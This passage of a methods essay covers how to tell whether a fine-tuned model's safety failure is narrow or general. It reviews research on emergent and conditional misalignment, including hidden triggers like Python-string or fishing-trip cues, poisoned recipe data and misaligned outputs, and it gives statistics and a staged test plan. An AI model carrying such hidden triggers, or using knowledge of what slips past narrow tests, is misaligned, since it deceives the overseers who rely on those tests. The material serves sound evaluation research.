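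Their results also cast doubt on the idea that ordinary fine-tuning reliably produces a general loss. Harmfulness usually rose in the first two epochs and then fell. By the last epoch, only the smallest Llama was more harmful on average than before fine-tuning, whereas in the earlier study compliance had either kept rising or stayed high. The studies may disagree partly because they used different measures. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the smallest Llama on Alpaca and applied both judges, compliance rose between the first and last epochs while harmfulness fell.

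The measured change in safety also depends on the choice of prompts. After training on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was clearly safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another of the four collections. Each collection has hundreds of prompts on many topics, so a tester could use a large, varied set and still be wrong about whether the model became more or less safe on other kinds of prompts.

### Emergent misalignment

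The failures so far involve harmful requests, but in emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated, harmless questions. Betley and colleagues first reported this in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the model did not mention. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, while a version trained on secure code did not.

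The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards because the behaviour was interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The choice of R as a seed prompt has the same bias.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training separate versions of each on insecure and secure code with two seeds. In their test, a model completes each of 240 unfinished sentences three times, including one about being betrayed by a trusted person. They counted a model as affected if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. Two models were affected with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither. The two affected with both seeds were the only instruction-tuned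 models tested that had more than 200 billion parameters.

Training on bad medical advice had a much larger effect, making all 12 models worse on the same test. However, the test's questions are about harm and human safety, so some of that decline is the models doing what they were trained to do. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, is less closely related to the training, and scores on it fell for seven of the 12 models.

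Even within the insecure-code experiment, the losses differed by test. Of 15 runs that got worse on TruthfulQA or on the sentence completions, only five got worse on both. In the affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared, so a slightly earlier checkpoint could have passed the tests.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the extent of the loss more systematically. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each of the 104 resulting models for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, using 3,202 prompts. They left out prompts from the same subject area as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly changed.

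If a behaviour appeared in a share r of responses before training and r′ after it, its score is

(r′ − r)/(1 − r)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that every response now shows the behaviour. This makes rare and common behaviours comparable, though it can mislead. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.43 for deception, but the models already gave deceptive responses to 46–70% of these prompts before training. From a starting rate of 50%, a score of 0.43 is a rise to about 71%.

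Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the scores ranged from 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B to almost zero for Qwen3.8 27B. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on tests of ability, so part of its score may come from the kind of damage that Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe. The result for Qwen3.8 may reflect the training method instead of robustness. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and in this model the added weights did not cover an important part of most layers.

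The study found no clear link between susceptibility and size. This seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, but their correlation depended on models above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in this study has 70 billion. The two studies' results roughly agree for smaller models trained on insecure code. After that training, the eight models in this study gave almost no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, though their discrimination score rose by 0.18.

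Models with the same overall rate often behaved differently. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Scores for dangerous content, the behaviour closest to unsafe compliance, averaged 0.64 for Ministral, 0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.03 for Gemma 4 31B. A loss can therefore be general, in that it affects behaviour unrelated to the training, and still barely change how a model responds to some kinds of harmful request. Which questions a model fails on may depend partly on its state before the training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict scores on individual questions from how the model had represented them before fine-tuning.

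Some of the measured effect may be an artefact. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same responses with different judge versions and cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on odd but harmless data. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet humour, 4.5% did. A rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence that harmful training data has affected the model's behaviour more broadly. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) goes further, reporting that the effect appears and disappears with seemingly minor properties of the training data.

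Variations of R are not enough to find this kind of loss, because they all ask for harmful help. A tester could also ask both models a few dozen ordinary open-ended questions, which might reveal it.

### Every topic, but only in one context

Some models are misaligned on almost any subject, provided the prompt resembles their training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models the eight standard questions, which have nothing to do with programming. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, the rates rose to 22% and 31% with only 20% insecure code in training.

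A second experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. One in five was a fish recipe with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned a fishing trip instead. Further training on good examples did not reliably remove this kind of trigger. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, models previously trained on insecure code could give safe answers to the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained code-related cues.

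The early version of Claude Opus 4 had a similar pattern, failing on many topics under harmful system prompts. Here, though, the trigger is a harmless request for a Python string, and a tester could try R on thirty topics, in ten languages and under several roles without ever making that request. The best guide to such triggers is the training change. If the new data consists of customer emails, some variations should look like customer emails. An outside tester who doesn't know what was in the data can't choose variations this way.

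Images can make a similar difference. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma 3 4B on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. On unrelated questions, its misalignment score out of 100 was 71 when the question came with a picture and 41 when it was text only. With fewer trainable weights, the scores were 39 and 1, so a text-only test would have found almost no misalignment. The 39 may be unreliable, because the paper reports the same value and margin of error for a different experiment. The questions asked with pictures were also different from the text-only ones, and each score uses the worst of three responses.

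### Has anyone tested the tests?

A brief search found no study that ran a set of perturbations on both models with known narrow failures and models with known broad ones. Dubiński and colleagues came closest. They knew what they had put into the training data, so they could choose cues that matched it and check whether those cues brought out the failure. A tester investigating R usually lacks that knowledge.

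*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tests part of the question. After trying hand-written prompts on several fine-tuned models, the researchers had an automated auditor hold 20 ten-turn conversations with each model and kept the 50 user messages that elicited the most harmful replies from it. They then tested every model on the pooled messages. For the models trained with the paper's own method, the pool revealed no weakness that the hand-written prompts had missed. An automated audit like this is useful for finding gaps in a set of variations, though it can also miss a trigger.

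To validate the tests properly, researchers would plant the failures themselves, so that they knew the right answers from the training data rather than from another safety test. Some models would comply only with one wording or in one role. Others would have lost refusal almost completely. Fraser and colleagues recount that Llama 2 models went from refusing every unsafe instruction to refusing about 1% after training on harmful examples. Models with a trigger like the fishing trip would fall in between. People who did not know which model was which would then run the perturbations and judge whether each model's failure was input-specific or general.

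Such a trial would need many models. Even if the testers judged 20 independent narrow cases correctly, the true error rate for such cases could still be as high as 14%. Extreme cases would also be easier to judge than the partial losses that most fine-tuning seems to cause, and planted failures may not behave like accidental ones. Without such a trial, a rule like "general if more than half the variations fail" is a convention with an unknown error rate.

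## How many variations a verdict needs

One failing variation can show that a failure extends beyond R's exact words if the failure recurs and the earlier model passes the same prompt. Showing that failures are rare, or detecting a small difference between two models, takes many more variations. No single number suits every claim, so the tester has to decide what to claim before choosing how many variations to run.

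### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the changed model responds safely to all n variations. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. As with repeated runs, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ if the variations are independent. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent variations, none failing | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
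|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

Ten safe responses are compatible with a model that fails on a quarter of such prompts. When all n responses are safe and n is at least 30, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. With 30 variations, a single failure raises the bound from 9.5% to about 15%.

Standard safety benchmarks are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful response to one prompt in 1,000. StrongREJECT, with 313 prompts, would find no failures in that model 73% of the time, and AdvBench, with 520, would find none 59% of the time. Reducing the chance of finding none to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight test sets the paper reviews has 2,100.

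The bound on the failure rate applies only to prompts like those in the test. If sixty polite English paraphrases produce no failures, the rate for such paraphrases is probably below 5%, but the result is no evidence about the rate for Welsh prompts.

A claim that the training change made the model worse needs a different calculation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Evan Miller, gives a formula for the number of independent prompts needed to detect a difference of size δ between two models. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the formula is

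n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²

where v is the variance of the difference between the models' results on a single prompt. With one safe-or-unsafe label per model, v is the share of prompts on which the models disagree, minus δ². If 35% of variations fail only on the changed model and 5% only on the earlier one, the rise is 30 points and about 27 variations are enough. If the shares are 20% and 5%, the rise is 15 points and the tester needs about 80. For shares of 7.5% and 2.5%, a rise of 5 points, it takes about 300.

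### Forty prompts with the information of thirteen

These figures all assume independent prompts, but variations in the same family tend to succeed or fail together. If the changed model refuses R in one Welsh translation, it will probably refuse R in another.

The design effect measures how much information this similarity costs. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, following the statistician Leslie Kish, as the variance of an estimate from grouped data divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. For groups of equal size, it is approximately

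1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of variations in each family and r is the correlation within families, meaning the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between families. When r is 0, variations in one family are no more alike than variations in different families. When r is 1, they all give the same result, so each family counts as one prompt.

Suppose a tester uses eight families of five variations, counting each language or encoding as its own family, and the correlation within families, r, is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3, so the 40 prompts provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. If none produces a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 20%, compared with 7% for 40 independent prompts.

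The 20% bound is approximate because its formula assumes independence, and the exact answer depends on how failures cluster. If half the families behave like one prompt copied five times and the other half like five independent prompts, the bound is about 13%. If failures occur only in certain families, where about 60% of variations fail, the bound is about 19%. The approximation is slightly cautious in both cases.

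A test without failures can't reveal r, because identical results have no variance to divide. The tester has to take r from a pilot or from earlier tests. A few results give an idea of its size:

- MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose by a factor of 1.88. That implies an r of about 0.28, so the 2,500 prompts carry the information of about 700.
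- In Heverin's study, which varied each refused request 25 times, a standard statistical model for clustered counts gives an r of about 0.25 for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Here the group is the request, and its 25 variations are worth between three and four independent prompts.
- *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times. On one benchmark, r ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth fewer than two independent ones.

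None of these has measured families of variations on a single harmful request, so a cautious tester would assume 0.5 until a pilot gives a better figure.

### More families or more paraphrases

A family of m variations gives as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent prompts, where r is the correlation between results within the family. This number can never exceed 1/r. With r at 0.5, even a thousand paraphrases of one prompt give less information than two independent prompts, whereas adding more families increases the total without this limit.

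| Families | Variations in each | Prompts in total | Equivalent independent prompts | Approximate upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 13 | 20% |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 15 | 19% |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 16 | 17% |
| 16 | 5 | 80 | 27 | 11% |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 7% |

A new family of variations helps only if it is really different from the others, unlike the three forms that Zhou and colleagues made with the same translation software. Once a family has produced a failure, it is also worth testing more variations within it to find out how far the failure extends there.

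The choice of families also affects the average failure rate. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) tested nine models on mathematical theorems reworded in eight ways, and no model was the best on all eight. A tester comparing two models, such as the earlier and the changed one, could therefore make either look better by choosing suitable families. The tester should fix the families in advance and report the results for each one separately.

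The design effect applies to one model's failure rate and can mislead when two models answer the same prompts. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name, collected 2,400 responses but found that they were worth only 407 independent ones for comparing prompts. It did not apply this correction when comparing models, because those comparisons were paired, with every model answering every prompt. But a training change may weaken refusal mainly in certain prompt families, in which case the differences between the models are clustered too. Miller gives a standard error for that case, and *evalci* (2026) provides software for grouped and paired comparisons.

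### What three of five forms would have found

Zhou and colleagues took the requests on which a model failed in at least one of five forms and calculated what share of them a test with fewer forms would have caught. Averaged over the five models, one form caught 53%, two 73%, three 85% and four 93%. A single form caught 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The researchers warn that this curve describes only their five forms, which are not a sample from any defined population of forms. Even so, they conclude by recommending a budget of roughly three forms. The warning deserves more weight than the recommendation, because the curve reaches 100% at five forms by construction. The fifth form still added 7 points, so a sixth would probably have found more, and three forms would then have covered less than 85% of the larger total.

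The curve is more useful as evidence that the same requests tend to fail in several forms. If failures had been independent across forms, 26–58% of requests, depending on the model, would have failed in at least one form, but only 12–28% did.

### Errors from choosing what to count

R's first output can't count as evidence. Suppose a tester runs 500 harmful prompts once on each model, and every prompt has a 1% chance of failing on each model. About five prompts will fail only on the changed model, even though both models have the same failure rate, and the tester could pick any of them as R. The report should therefore state how many prompts the tester tried before finding R.

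The same bias can occur later in the test. If two Welsh variations fail and the tester writes 20 more in Welsh, adding those to the original set will raise the overall failure rate only because the tester wrote more prompts of the kind that had already failed. The follow-up prompts therefore need a separate result.

Another error is to call a failure general if even one variation produces it. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent trials. With enough trials, this rule would label almost every model's failure general, so the verdict would depend mostly on the number of variations tested.

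Thomas and Thomas found this effect in tests of ability. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 86% of prompts correctly but got every version right for only 50% of theorems. DeepSeek V3 scored 96.4% and 82% on the same measures. With about six versions per theorem and independent errors, we would expect models with these accuracies to get every version right for 40% and 80% of theorems. The difference in accuracy therefore explains most of the difference in consistency between the two models.

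For a fairer comparison, Thomas and Thomas compared the models on the 43 theorems that every model had answered correctly in the original wording. At least one rewording changed the answer on 41.9% of these for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 4.7% for DeepSeek V3. These rates would also rise with more rewordings, but all the models received the same ones.

A faulty variation or a wrong label can also produce a failure by itself. Thomas and Thomas audited 15 of their automatically generated paraphrases of one type and found that 47% had changed the meaning.

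For the most severe harms, a developer may reasonably block a release after one confirmed failure. That is a decision about acceptable risk, and the failure may still be specific to one input.

### Estimating the number of variants

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose a way to find the number of variants from data. It has four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error and how often the estimate may exceed it. They suggest an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded less than 10% of the time.
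2. Define the full set of variants that keep the meaning, such as every combination of instruction wording, answer order and punctuation.
3. Run a reference model on a large number of variants, such as 100, and treat its average and variance as the true values. Then compare smaller samples with these values to find the smallest sample size that stays within the acceptable error.
4. Draw that many variants at random, run every model on them, and report the spread of scores as well as the average.

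They applied this to five models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The number of variants needed depended on both the benchmark and the model. Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many variants as the larger Llama 3.3 70B, so testing a smaller model could give a safe number for a larger one.

The method assumes that the tester draws variants independently from a defined set, with each variant equally likely. Forty handwritten variations of R don't meet these assumptions. Treating the result on 100 variants as the truth also makes large samples look too accurate, since a sample of all 100 has no error by construction.

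A bigger obstacle is that each variant in *ReliableEval* is a complete benchmark of at least 198 questions in a new format, so its score is already an average. A single variation of R, run once, gives only one result, safe or unsafe. If the true failure rate is 50%, estimating it to within 1 percentage point with 90% probability takes about 6,800 independent variations. A more realistic target is to estimate it to within 10 points, which takes about 70.

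Some prompts don't have that many good rewordings. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) used the method's rewording procedure to write up to ten versions of each of 236 questions about language and literature, but got no acceptable rewording for 14 of them.

### Choosing the number of runs

Miller also gives a rule for how often to run each prompt. With n independent prompts and K runs of each, the variance of the average failure rate is

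(V + W/K)/n

V is the variance in failure rates across prompts, and W is the variance of a single response to a given prompt, averaged over prompts. Increasing K, the number of runs per prompt, reduces only W/K, so once W/K is much smaller than V, further runs add little.

Suppose the prompts' failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Then V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one run per prompt, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds. Adding prompts reduces the contributions of both V and W. In this example, 300 responses give a standard error of 5.8 percentage points with 30 variations and ten runs each, 3.7 points with 100 variations and three runs each, and 2.9 points with 300 variations and one run each. But a person has to write and check each variation, whereas another run takes very little work,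 so 30 variations with ten runs each may be the practical choice.

A pilot can provide estimates of V and W. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes running 100 randomly chosen questions ten times each and using the results to choose K. For a perturbation test, running 20 variations ten times each would give rough estimates.

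Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 as an easier way to remove W. If prompts with a failure rate above 50% always fail at temperature 0 and the others never do, V rises in this example from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single run at temperature 1, so the tester gains no precision.

The rule assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from a larger population and that the tester wants to estimate an average, so it is poorly suited to finding rare failures.

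### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer may also want to know about failures that no practical test would reveal. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which studies rare errors on mathematics problems, left out some model-problem pairs because failures were too rare to measure within its budget.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from smaller tests. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then plot each of these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The points should lie close to a straight line, which they extend to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set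 of queries.

In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour once in 10,000 responses, and the worst in 1,000 produces it once in 1,000 responses. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −4 to −3, a factor of ¾. Two more tenfold increases give −2.25 and about −1.7, so the worst query in 100,000 would produce the behaviour in about 2% of responses.

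Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful output or keyword, which takes much less compute than sampling and judging whole responses. A smaller experiment with repeated sampling also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

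The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers break the first assumption, and a new group of users would too. Forty variations from eight deliberately different families are also unsuitable for the method, because they don't represent any stream of real requests. The method is better suited to estimating how often a known type of failure will occur after release than to deciding whether R's failure is general.

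*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) takes a related approach by predicting, for a new prompt, a minimum number of safe responses that will probably come before the first unsafe one. The guarantee holds on average across prompts, so the prediction for R could still be wrong.

### A staged test plan

The plan below combines these points. Another tester could reasonably choose different thresholds, but whoever runs the test has to set them before seeing any results, along with the prompts, the judge's instructions and the budget.

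In this plan, a variation or request counts as a new failure if the changed model's failure rate on it is at least 30 percentage points higher than the earlier model's, based on 20 responses from each model. Two equally safe models would show such a gap by chance on at most about 4% of prompts.

| Stage | Prompts for each model | Result that ends the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat R | R unchanged, 50 runs | The gap between the models is under 30 points: report both rates |
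| 2. Vary R | 40 variations in eight families, 20 runs each | No variation newly fails: the failure is specific to R's wording |
| 3. Change the request | 30 other harmful requests on varied topics, 20 runs each | At most 1 newly fails: the failure is confined to R or a few requests. At least 12 newly fail: it is general |
| 4. Extend stage 3 | 30 more requests, 20 runs each | Of all 60, at most 5 newly fail: confined. At least 19: general. Otherwise: undecided |

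A small gap at stage 1 doesn't prove that R is safe. There may be a rare failure that takes more runs to detect than this plan provides.

If no variation newly fails at stage 2, the approximate upper bound is 20%, assuming that r is no higher than 0.5. This verdict covers only R, because other requests may have their own failures. If some variations newly fail, their families determine the form of the next prompts. The tester puts the 30 new requests into the forms in which R failed, including its original form, and divides each request's 20 runs among those forms. For example, if R failed only in Welsh and English, each new request gets ten runs in each language. A general verdict then applies to those forms.

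Each request counts once at stages 3 and 4, however many variations it has, so similarity between those variations doesn't inflate the evidence. The tester still has to choose requests that differ from one another. A general verdict also requires that significantly more requests got worse than got better by the same margin, according to a McNemar test. Otherwise the model may only have become more erratic. The tester also runs harmless requests and comprehension controls alongside every stage.

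The limits of 1 and 12 requests out of 30, and of 5 and 19 out of 60, are used to decide whether the true share of newly failing requests is below or above 20%. At each look, the chance of a wrong answer in either direction is at most 2.5%, so the chance over both looks stays below 5%.

*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to evaluating models for software engineering, recommends similar adaptive sampling, which continues until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out. Stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant is riskier. A tester who compares two equally safe models and checks five times at the 5% level as the data accumulate will find a significant difference about 14% of the time. Testers should also prepare the second set of 30 requests before stage 3 begins, so that the first results can't influence it.

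The plan works well when the answer is clear. If the true share of requests that newly fail is 5%, it returns "confined" about 93% of the time, and if the share is half, it almost always returns "general". If the share is 15%, it ends undecided nearly nine times in ten, because 60 requests are too few to reliably distinguish 15% from 20%.

An undecided report should still give the counts and the range of failure rates consistent with them. With 9 new failures in 60, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 27%. A developer worried about a severe harm may treat that result as a general failure until there is more evidence. For a firmer answer, the tester can write a new plan with a larger set of fresh requests, but adding requests to the old set until the tester reaches a verdict would defeat the purpose of the stopping rule.
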